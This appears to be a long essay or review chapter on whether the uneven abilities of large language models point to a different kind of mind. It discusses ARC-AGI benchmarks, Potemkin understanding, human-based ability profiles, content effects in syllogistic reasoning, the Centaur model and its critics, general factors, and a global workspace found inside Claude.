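ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how earlier models failed. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that one action rotated a container and, soon afterwards, that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined these into a plan to rotate the container and then dip it to reproduce a pattern. The foundation concludes that the models saw what happened but couldn't use it to build a model of the game.

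Others blame perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* claims in its full title that perception, not planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. People see coloured shapes on a screen, while a model may receive the same screen as 4,096 numbers, and models have trouble with shapes, as the last section described. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* rejects this explanation, citing an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. In a variant of one game, the model scored 0 per cent alone and 97.1 per cent with a harness from researchers at Duke, so it could evidently perceive the grid. In another game, it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness.

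This experiment rules out perception as the obstacle only in the first game, and only if the harness didn't make the grid easier to read. But it shows that a model can score zero on a game and still have most of the ability needed to play it. The researchers built their harness with a few of the games in mind, and it didn't help with others, which shows why ARC Prize keeps such harnesses off its official list.

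### Gaps that close in a year

ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, uses static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's attempts succeeded 62 per cent of the time and took a median of 2.2 minutes. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent in July 2026.

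Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose in the same way, but faster. The best score was 0.50 per cent when the benchmark was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness in September.

Practice probably explains some of this. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that companies, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train it on the successful reasoning. The foundation saw a sign of such training when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching the ARC puzzles' colour code, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC.

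As the repairs to the reversal curse suggested, a failure that training can remove is weak evidence of a different kind of cognition. Most four-year-olds say that there is more water when someone pours it from a wide glass into a tall one, and a few years later they answer correctly. Nobody thinks the child has become a different kind of mind, and we have no better reason to think that OpenAI's models changed kinds between o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

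However, the failures might persist on less familiar puzzles. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved far less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on puzzles of a particular genre. Witness is one person's benchmark and can't show what Anthropic trained on, but the result is what one would expect if practice had closed the gap only for familiar kinds of puzzles.

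Gans has a model in which improvement never removes jaggedness. He imagines an AI's knowledge as a bridge whose pylons are the tasks it can do for certain. Between pylons it has to guess from its nearest knowledge, and long spans sag. Suppose that the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80 per cent of the way on long ones, so the average span that she experiences is:

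0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Suppose a bridge has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. If engineers double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the bridge safer, but a person crossing it still spends 80 per cent of the way on the longer ones. In the same way, a larger model may fail less often while its abilities remain just as uneven.

Gans's model applies to any system that has patchy knowledge and fills in the gaps, including a student who revised some chapters and skipped others. If it describes LLMs correctly, jaggedness could be permanent without being a sign of a different kind of mind.

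The ARC series can't settle whether new failures will always replace the ones AI overcomes, because its designers deliberately look for new failures. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". As long as such tasks exist, a good designer will find them, and the latest test will show a gap. The ARC Prize Foundation's current plans are more telling. It is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself, neither of which is easy for humans. This suggests that easy puzzles of this type that AI can't solve may be running out, even though models still fail at simple visual comparisons.

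### The type of failure

The kind of failure may matter more than the number of failures. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three leading models to write a web application for practising three chess endgames, each of which the player can win in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but they often set up impossible positions, such as one in which Black is already in check and it is White's turn. Mineault and colleagues call this error "alien" and write that a novice programmer might struggle with the draggable pieces but would at least check that the application did its job.

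Mineault and colleagues think this unevenness comes from missing training data. People monitor their own work, notice when they are stuck and try something else, but they mostly do this in their heads and leave no record on the web. A model trained on what people write therefore learns the results of this process better than the process itself. The researchers propose training models on recordings of the process, including eye movements, brain activity and people thinking aloud.

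An error can be alien, in the sense that no competent person would make it, and still come from a gap in training. Mineault and colleagues prefer this explanation, and they expect better data to make models fail in more human ways. They have good reason to care about the type of error, because a colleague whose mistakes we can foresee is easier to work with than one who makes fewer mistakes in places where nobody would look.

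They also offer a way to measure the type of failure. Suppose that a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success is then e^(−rt), where t is the length of the task and r is the risk per minute. Let t80 be the length of task at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and t50 the length at which it succeeds half the time. Then:

t80 / t50 = ln(1/0.8) / ln(1/0.5) ≈ 0.32

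If the risk falls during the work, because the worker learns the task or recovers from errors, the ratio is lower. Mineault and colleagues estimate it at about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and 0.04 for people. From GPT-4 to Mythos, t50 rose 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, while the ratio hardly changed.

This is a better candidate for a sign of a different kind of cognition than any puzzle score, since it stayed the same while the models' abilities changed enormously. But the human figure may mislead, because it presumably pools many people, some much better at the tasks than others. The weaker ones drop out early, leaving those who were always likely to finish, so the group's risk of failure falls over time even if each person's risk stays constant. Runs of a single model don't vary in this way, so a fair comparison would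 need many attempts by the same person.

Some independent evidence suggests that people handle long tasks better than AI agents do. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on AI research tasks in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts with a two-hour limit, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours. The comparison used models that companies have since replaced several times.

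### Potemkin understanding

A test can also mislead us about what a model understands. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and two colleagues begin by explaining why exams work for people. A teacher can't show a pupil every poem to find out whether he understands what a haiku is, but a few questions are enough because pupils misunderstand haiku in a limited number of familiar ways. She picks questions that catch each mistake, such as thinking that haiku must rhyme or counting words instead of syllables.

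Mancoridis and colleagues call such questions a keystone set. Their definition is roughly this:

1. Take all the ways in which people might interpret a concept, only one of which is correct.
2. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that gives the right answer to all of them is the correct one.
3. A system whose possible interpretations include some that no person would have may answer every question in the set correctly and still have the concept wrong.

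Suppose a machine accepts any short poem that mentions a season. It will pass the teacher's exam unless one of her bad examples is such a poem, and she has no reason to include one because no pupil makes that mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call this false appearance of understanding a potemkin. They conclude that tests designed for people are informative about an LLM only if it misunderstands in the ways that people do.

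They then looked for potemkins in seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to use the concept in three ways and scored its failures on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance.

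| Task | Failure rate after a correct definition |
|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 |
| Produce an example | 0.40 |
| Edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 0.40 |

In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

This evidence assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, but some students recite a definition correctly and then get the example wrong. The results show that a model's definition of a concept is a poor guide to whether it understands the concept, which is not very surprising because the model has read thousands of definitions. They don't show how much worse a guide it is than a student's definition, because that depends on how people would do on the same tasks.

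The argument about exams is stronger than the experiment, and it raises a problem for the profile argument. To show that a system has X without Y, we need tests that measure X and Y in that system, but most ability tests have been validated only on people. If the system is a different kind of mind, we can't assume that passing a test means it has X. If we can assume this because it misunderstands things as we do, then it is less alien than the profile argument implies. Researchers can address this by testing X in so many different uses that a strange misunderstanding would show up somewhere. A short exam isn't enough for this, but a machine doesn't get tired, so they can test it at length.

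### Profiles built on human tests

Several groups have nevertheless built profiles of AI systems from theories of human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which mental tests people tend to do well on together. The paper divides intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 points each, so a system that matches a well-educated adult on all of them scores 100.

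| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

This supplies a norm and a list of abilities, but it can show only the deficits in a jagged profile. Each score stops at 10, so a model that knows more than any professor gets the same mark as a well-educated adult. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice of the kind that Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to.

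GPT-5's lowest score was zero, for storing new long-term memories. The patient HM lost the same ability, so this weakness resembles a human impairment rather than an alien kind of mind. The score is also partly due to design, since GPT-5's developers don't let its weights change as it talks to people.

Google DeepMind's framework deals with the problem of scales better. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a system by the percentage of people it outperforms. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tests as the system, with the same instructions and tools. The tests would be private, so that no model could have trained on them. This framework too has ten faculties, including attention, learning and metacognition (knowledge of and control over one's own thinking).

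Percentiles on mathematics and attention are comparable, so a system at the 99th on one and the 10th on the other would show a clear crossover with ordinary people, doing better than almost all of them on the first and worse than most on the second. But the three profiles in Burnell and colleagues' paper describe hypothetical systems, and several faculties still lack good tests. Burnell and colleagues also say that their framework covers what a system can do, not how it does it. They expect to find cognitive processes in machines that humans lack, and a list of human faculties would leave these out.

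In the third example, Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues gave 18 models an ordinary IQ test, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*. The largest models had estimated IQs of 111 to 131, where 100 is the human average. The best scored about 125 on text questions and about 103 on visual questions. None solved more than 20 per cent of the missing-number puzzles, and none could count shapes hidden in an overlapping pattern. The second failure fits their trouble with overlapping figures on the clinical tests.

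Although the study came out in 2026, the models Petrova names are from the time of GPT-4, so newer ones may well do better. A bigger problem is what an IQ means for a machine, since a single number is useful for people only because their scores on different tests tend to correlate. Such tests also assume, according to The Yale Review, that the person taking them has not memorised large parts of the internet. This test first appeared in 1996, so people have had plenty of time to discuss it online.

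Prunty and colleagues avoid some of these problems by taking their questions from AI benchmarks and rating the demands of each. They profiled six AI systems and found that scores varied more between abilities than between model families. This pattern of strengths and weaknesses therefore seems to be common to current AI systems, not specific to one company's product. As with the visual tests, the cause could be a shared design or just similar training text.

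### Uneven people and selected failures

Human skill is uneven too. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave the correct solution to a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, and hundreds of readers with doctorates wrote to tell her she was wrong. An outside observer who compared this error with the same readers' published research could also find human intelligence puzzling.

Prunty and colleagues give the best answer to the objection that human abilities are uneven too. Employers choosing between human candidates look at special skills and take the rest for granted. Candidates differ in what they know about tax law, but nearly every adult can follow a conversation and recognise a cup. An AI system can lack abilities this basic, which would surprise an employer who took them for granted. This is a real difference between humans and AI, but it could come from different training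 rather than a different kind of cognition.

The other objection is that people pick out the strange results afterwards and leave out the ordinary ones, such as a chatbot counting the kiwis correctly. Juola and Plunkett raised the same objection to neurologists' case studies.

Gans's bridge gives a partial reply. Users don't choose to fall into the gaps, but they spend more of their time in the long ones than a simple average of the gaps suggests. A person's impression that AI fails surprisingly often may therefore be more accurate than a benchmark's average. But this concerns how often failures occur, and doesn't justify treating one selected failure as evidence of a different kind of mind.

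Predicting a model's failures beforehand avoids the problem of picking them afterwards. Mineault and colleagues admit that this is hard for people, and warn that their own chess example may no longer work by the time anyone reads it. They also mention notable progress in building machine learning systems that predict when other systems will succeed. If a program can predict a model's failures and we can't, then the failures have a pattern, and some of the jaggedness comes from our expecting abilities to go together in a model as they do in people.

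## Human-like patterns of success and error

People can predict some of a model's failures because they make the same mistakes. If LLMs had a different kind of mind, we would expect their mistakes to differ from ours, so shared mistakes are evidence against the profile argument. They are stronger evidence than shared successes, because many methods lead to the right answer and far fewer lead to the same wrong one.

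A child with a pencil, a shopkeeper with an abacus and a pocket calculator will all get 408 for 17 × 24, so we can infer almost nothing from their agreement about how each did the sum. But suppose two people both answer 102. Someone multiplying in columns gets this answer by forgetting to shift the second row, which means adding 68 and 34 instead of 68 and 340. If people who use columns make this slip once in 20 attempts, and people who use other methods answer 102 once in 1,000, then someone using columns is 50 times as likely to give that answer as someone using another method.

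A teacher who saw 102 on two papers might also suspect that one pupil had copied from the other. LLMs are trained on an enormous number of human answers, so the same suspicion applies to them.

### Believable conclusions

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. People find it hard to separate validity from truth. For example, the argument "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid (provided there are any canines), but many people reject it because the conclusion is absurd. It is easy to accept "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines" because the conclusion is true, even though the argument is invalid. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on reasoning a content effect.

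*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) compares people and LLMs on three kinds of reasoning problem. On simple inferences, both were fairly reliable and the content made only a modest difference. On syllogisms like those above, believable conclusions biased both. The third was the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards, such as A, K, 4 and 7, and have to choose which to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, but most people forget the 7. They do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, because they readily see that they need to check a 16-year-old. The models also did better with realistic rules.

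Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause inside ten open models. They wrote 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 types, half with true conclusions and half with false. The table gives the accuracy of one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Argument | Conclusion | Answering at once | Reasoning step by step first |
|---|---|---|---|
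| Valid | True | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid | False | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 86.6% |

They measured the content effect as the average advantage the model gets when truth and validity point the same way:

content effect = ½ × [(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] = 34.8 points

With step-by-step reasoning, the effect fell to 9.6 points. In Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to reason at length, it fell from 21.3 points to 1.4.

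The team then took a model's average internal activity when it called arguments valid and subtracted its average when it called them invalid, which gave a direction in the space of possible activity. They did the same for statements that the model called true or false. The two directions had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The validity direction had little similarity to the directions for other concepts they tried, such as whether a request was harmless. Pushing the model's activity in the "true" direction made it accept arguments it had called invalid. Models in which the two directions were closer also had larger content effects.

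These models make the mistake partly because they represent "valid" and "true" in similar ways. The leading explanation for people is instead dual-process theory, which holds that a fast, intuitive way of thinking reacts to whether the conclusion is believable, and a slower, deliberate one sometimes corrects it. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning fits this theory quite well. But the theory is about two ways of thinking and the experiment is about two overlapping representations, so both could be right about the same mind, or people and models could make the same mistake for unrelated reasons.

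### Do the biases last?

The content effect has almost disappeared in some later models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models, and 12 did better when logic agreed with intuition. The average difference was 10.8 points, but it varied widely between models.

| Model | Logic agrees with intuition | Logic conflicts with intuition |
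|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee the improvement, since the Qwen model in this table was trained that way and still has a gap of 28 points. Size doesn't guarantee it either, since GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than the Llama model. A very small gap may also be noise. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition to build systems that judge logic regardless of content, notes that the competition's measure can heavily penalise an accurate system for a few errors in a small sample.

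Earlier sections treated a failure that disappears with a new model as weak evidence of a different kind of mind. For consistency, a human-like mistake that disappears should also count as weak evidence of a similar mind. Gemini 2.5 Pro makes too few mistakes on these syllogisms to compare them with human mistakes.

Other biases seem more persistent. *DERELAB* (2026) tested models on arguments that new information can overturn, as when we conclude that a bird can fly and then learn that it is a penguin. In 17 of the 19 combinations of model and problem type, the models showed a significant confirmation bias, sticking to their earlier belief when the evidence went against it. GPT-5-mini recognised that new information weakened its conclusion 95.4 per cent of the time, but only 20.3 per cent of its revised answers were correct.

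People also admit that the evidence is against a belief and keep believing it. But it isn't clear that GPT-5-mini has the same problem. Its bias score was 0.67 on the problems with the most complicated updates, which included conflicting sources and distracting facts, and about zero on simpler ones. This looks more like difficulty working out the combined effect of several changes than attachment to an opinion.

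### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) try to reproduce human patterns of choice with Centaur, an LLM they trained on the results of psychology experiments. They rewrote 160 experiments by hand as text transcripts, each containing everything one participant read, chose and learned from the outcomes. The collection, Psych-101, covers 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. Many of the experiments are about learning and decision-making, such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts.

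The researchers started with Llama 3.1, an open LLM with 70 billion parameters. They kept its weights fixed and added a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They trained these new weights to make the participants' actual choices more probable, without scoring the model's predictions of the rest of the text. Training took about five days on one chip.

Their measure of error is the average, over all choices, of

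−ln p(the choice the person made)

where p is the probability that the model gave to that choice. On participants it had not seen in training, Centaur's error was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. This is equivalent to giving people's actual choices a probability of about 64 per cent, against 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models on all but one of the experiments for which the team had one.

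Centaur also did well on experiments that differed from its training data. It was trained on a decision task about spaceships looking for treasure, and it predicted people's choices in a version about magic carpets. Its training data included no experiment with exactly three slot machines, yet its error on one was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the specialised model, which was barely better than guessing. On logical reasoning, which the team had left out of the training data altogether, Centaur gave people's answers a probability of only about 19 per cent, but this was still higher than Llama's 15 per cent.

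In an earlier study, people were much worse at predicting an artificial agent's choices in simple economic games than at predicting other people's. Centaur showed the same pattern, correctly predicting people's choices 64 per cent of the time and the agent's 35 per cent of the time.

Centaur's uncertainty about a choice also predicted how long people took to make it, and its internal activity was better than Llama's at predicting the brain scans of 94 people doing the decision task. The brain result is less impressive than it sounds, because a network with thousands of internal units gives a statistical model many variables with which to predict a brain scan. Binz and colleagues say that this kind of analysis was possible only because Centaur's activity is so rich.

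### What the critics found

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, object that predicting someone's next choice is much easier than behaving like her. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The left one pays out more often for the first 50 turns, and then the right one does. She notices the change after a few turns, so she plays the left machine for the first 53 turns and the right one for the last 47. The rule "she will do what she did last time" correctly predicts 98 of her last 99 choices. But if the rule plays by itself, starting on the left machine, it chooses that machine all 100 times, even after the right one starts paying out more often.

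Centaur had a milder version of this problem. When it played a similar game by itself, it adapted only weakly after the payouts changed, and in some runs not at all. Llama predicted the choices less accurately but came closer to switching machines as it should. Those choices came from a simple simulated learner, not from people, so the result is better evidence of a gap between predicting and acting than of a difference from humans.

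The other two tasks used human data. In one, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because what they learn will be useful for longer. Centaur did not reproduce this pattern when it played by itself, although the task was in its training data. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration on the same task, but they compared total rewards and a summary measure of exploration, whereas Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed from turn to turn.

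The last was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test that wasn't in the training data. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number, using feedback to work out which rule applies, and the examiner changes the rule without telling them. Centaur kept using the old rule, or failed to stick to the new one, much more often than people did.

Others questioned whether Centaur's predictions depend on the experiments at all. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it could outperform the specialised models with no task in the prompt, apparently by exploiting regularities in the sequence of a person's choices. When they removed the earlier choices instead, it did worse than the specialised models on some tasks. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions with one telling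 it to answer "J" every time. Centaur did not follow this instruction and still beat the specialised models on all four tasks they tried. They concluded that it does not really understand instructions.

This conclusion is too strong. Centaur's task was to predict what a participant would do, and the prompt still contained her earlier choices, which weren't all J. Anyone asked to predict her next choice would also have ignored an order that she was plainly not following. Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the altered versions, so it must make some use of them.

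The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues ran the most telling test. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (*Science* news, 2025) reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in their test, whereas people manage about seven. Bowers also got Centaur to report reaction times of a thousandth of a second. These results matter more than a poor score on an unfamiliar task, because limited short-term memory helps explain many human mistakes.

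Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analog clock but works quite differently inside. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise argues that two systems can do the same thing by entirely different mechanisms. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that even if Centaur had passed these tests, nobody would have learned much about the mind, because a successful prediction isn't an explanation.

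Binz and colleagues could answer that a good predictor is still useful to psychologists. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) offers some support. AI agents developed theories of human choice from experiments in which Centaur stood in for the participants, with 25 simulated people in each, and these theories could also predict results from ten experiments on real people. But the ability to predict people is poor evidence that Centaur thinks as they do, since a neuropsychologist could predict HM's answers very well without having lost her own memory.

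### The general factor in models

LLMs' test scores also resemble people's in having a general factor, meaning that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance.

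Earlier analyses had mostly found something similar. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance across 591 models. Larger models scored higher on it, though each increase in size brought a smaller gain. They ask in their subtitle whether the factor indicates intelligence or achievement, which is a fair question because the models may have been trained on test material.

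The results depend on the choice of models and tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a factor that accounts for 90 per cent of the variance, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also reports almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Han and colleagues (2023) used 29 models and found several correlated factors instead of a single one, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The largest, comprehension, accounted for 33 per cent of the variance the tests shared.

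A general factor describes differences between LLMs, not how any one of them is organised, so a strong factor doesn't show that an LLM has the kind of all-purpose ability many people believe humans have. Suppose four AI systems each consist of a calculator and a dictionary program with no parts in common, and developers with bigger budgets build better versions of both. Arithmetic and vocabulary scores would then correlate across the systems, even though no system has an ability that serves both tasks.

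| System | Arithmetic | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 |
| B | 55 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 75 |
| D | 85 | 80 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.89. With two tests, if r is the correlation between them, the share of the variance that a single factor can account for is

(1 + r) / 2 = (1 + 0.89) / 2 ≈ 0.94

So these systems have a stronger general factor than the 156 real models. Yet deleting system D's calculator makes its arithmetic collapse and leaves its vocabulary score at 80, while deleting its dictionary does the opposite. Each system has two separate modules, and the general factor comes only from differences in the developers' budgets.

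The reverse is also possible. If four developers each trained one undivided network with the same budget, but split the training differently between arithmetic and vocabulary, the models that were better at one task would be worse at the other. There would then be no general factor, even though each model used a single mechanism for both tasks.

In people, too, good health and good schooling could raise many abilities together, even if each ability had its own mechanism. The patients HM and KF showed that short-term memory and the learning of new material are separable, and correlated scores among healthy people could not have refuted that.

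A general factor also can't show whether models have a jagged profile, because a correlation doesn't depend on the group's average score on each test. If all four systems scored 30 points lower on arithmetic, the correlation would still be 0.89. Models could therefore have the same general factor as people and all be very bad at something that every person finds easy. Theories such as the one behind Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities came from analyses of human scores, so they may not divide up a model's abilities correctly.

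### Three neuropsychological tests

Haznitrama and colleagues looked for weaknesses that the ten benchmarks might miss. They adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on people and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in text and image versions. On the text versions, the best models matched or beat a small group of people. On the image versions, and on harder versions of the tests, the models' scores mostly dropped.

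One test was Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver works out the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. In an earlier study, people got 81.4 per cent right when the patterns were pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues gave the patterns as strings of symbols to nine people, who got about 44 per cent right. The models did better with symbols than with pictures. GPT-5 got 54.0 per cent of the symbolic versions right when choosing from eight options and 60.5 per cent when writing its own answer.

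In the spatial memory test, the player opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it yet. The score is

(tokens found / tokens to find) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

so a player who finds six of eight tokens and makes 10 avoidable errors in 40 guesses scores 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. Eleven people averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. All the models had the full record, because they have no other way to know what they did before. Several still scored close to zero on the hardest version with images. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on one image version and 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text.

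The researchers conclude that people struggle to remember where they have looked, while LLMs struggle to use a record they already have. The patterns of error do differ, but the models improved when text was added, which suggests that much of their difficulty was in reading the record from an image. More models reached the human range on the card sorting test, which Centaur did so badly on, than on any other test. On the image versions of that test, the weaker models mostly went wrong after they had already found the right rule.

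Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which parts of the tests were hard for people and for models. The correlation was 0.79 for a typical pair of people, 0.79 between Gemini 3 Pro and people, and 0.72 between GPT-5 and people, but near zero or negative for the other eight models. The researchers conclude that current LLMs "do not possess the same kind of intelligence as humans".

Their own results make that hard to accept as a general claim, because two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were about as similar to people as people are to each other. Both were among the most capable of the ten, so the differences may shrink as models improve, although *More Accurate, Less Human* found no reliable trend of this kind in a shape-grouping task. With only 11 human participants, neither conclusion is very secure.

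### A workspace inside Claude

The evidence of similarity so far is mostly behavioural, and different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour. Evidence from inside the models would bear more directly on the third step of the profile argument, that a different organisation best explains the uneven abilities. Han and colleagues' separation of language from reasoning is one example. A more surprising example concerns what neuroscientists call the global workspace.

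The brain does most of its work, such as adjusting our posture or turning lines and curves into words, without our noticing. According to global workspace theory, a small part of this information enters a shared workspace, from which we can report it, hold it in mind, and reason with it. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic claimed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something similar had emerged in LLMs. They developed a technique to identify the internal representations that a model is ready to put into words. They found that the model can report these representations, summon and hold them on request, and use them for intermediate steps of reasoning that it doesn't write down. Many other processes in the network can also use them.

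The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, see "several points of close similarity" between Claude and the workspace the theory describes (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). They discussed Anthropic's experiments with one of its researchers while the work was in progress, and Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions. That probably made the experiments better, but it also means they are not entirely outside reviewers.

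This is moderately strong evidence for one similarity in organisation. The model's ability to report these representations adds little, since the researchers selected them for how readily they become words. Its use of them in silent reasoning is more interesting, because the selection did not guarantee it. However, the similarity is in what the workspace does, and a layered network and a brain may do it by quite different steps. A shared workspace may also suit any system that has to combine the results of many specialised processes. The resemblance would then be real, but a very alien mind might share it.

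### Learning from human text

The main objection to the behavioural evidence is that LLMs may have copied our patterns of error without having whatever produces them in us, since they learn to predict text that people wrote, mistakes included. Centaur is the extreme case, because its developers trained it to predict people's choices, including bad ones.

Text could also produce a content effect without the system copying human mistakes. People mostly argue for things that are true, and good arguments mostly have true conclusions. A system that learned from ordinary arguments could therefore learn that a believable conclusion is a useful sign of a sound argument, even if nobody had ever written down a mistaken judgement of validity. People might have picked up the habit in the same way. The shared error would then come from having learned the same thing about the world, which is a more substantial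 similarity than copying but still doesn't require the same mechanism.

Defenders of the similarity can reply that people also learn a lot from other people. The child who answers 102 made a mistake that exists only because schools teach multiplication in columns, but we don't conclude that she can't really multiply. An ability isn't fake just because a child or a model learned it from other people's work.

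Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, similarly argue that predicting text may require more than copying its surface. People write with aims, and a model that represents the writer's aims will predict the next word better than one that doesn't. They answer the objection that LLMs merely predict the next word by saying that evolution could be said to have made us "just next-child producers". They ask critics to apply the same standards to people and machines, and point out that people, too, often rely on memory for tasks that seem to call for reasoning. They argue that LLMs may have cognition of some sort, but say explicitly that they aren't trying to show that it is human-like.

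The reply from human learning is partly right, but it leaves out the fact that a child and her teacher have the same kind of brain. When she makes her teacher's mistakes, she probably makes them in the same way. An LLM learns from people without having a human brain, so we can learn about its mechanism only from errors that people don't pick up from each other.

Forgetting the eighth digit comes from a human limit, not from reading, and Centaur doesn't make this error despite its training on human choices. Similarly, in the spatial memory test, people forgot which boxes they had opened, while the models had a record and made other mistakes. The content effect, by contrast, depends on knowing what is true about dogs and cats, which a model can learn from text. On this limited evidence, LLMs share the errors that come from human knowledge more than the errors that come from human limits.

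To test the copying explanation more directly, researchers could train a small network on an invented world, as Zhu and colleagues did when they studied reversal, and give it only correct judgements of validity. If it still preferred believable conclusions, it could not have copied that preference from people. The experiment would not show whether large models learned theirs the same way, because their training text contains both facts about the world and the mistakes people make about them.
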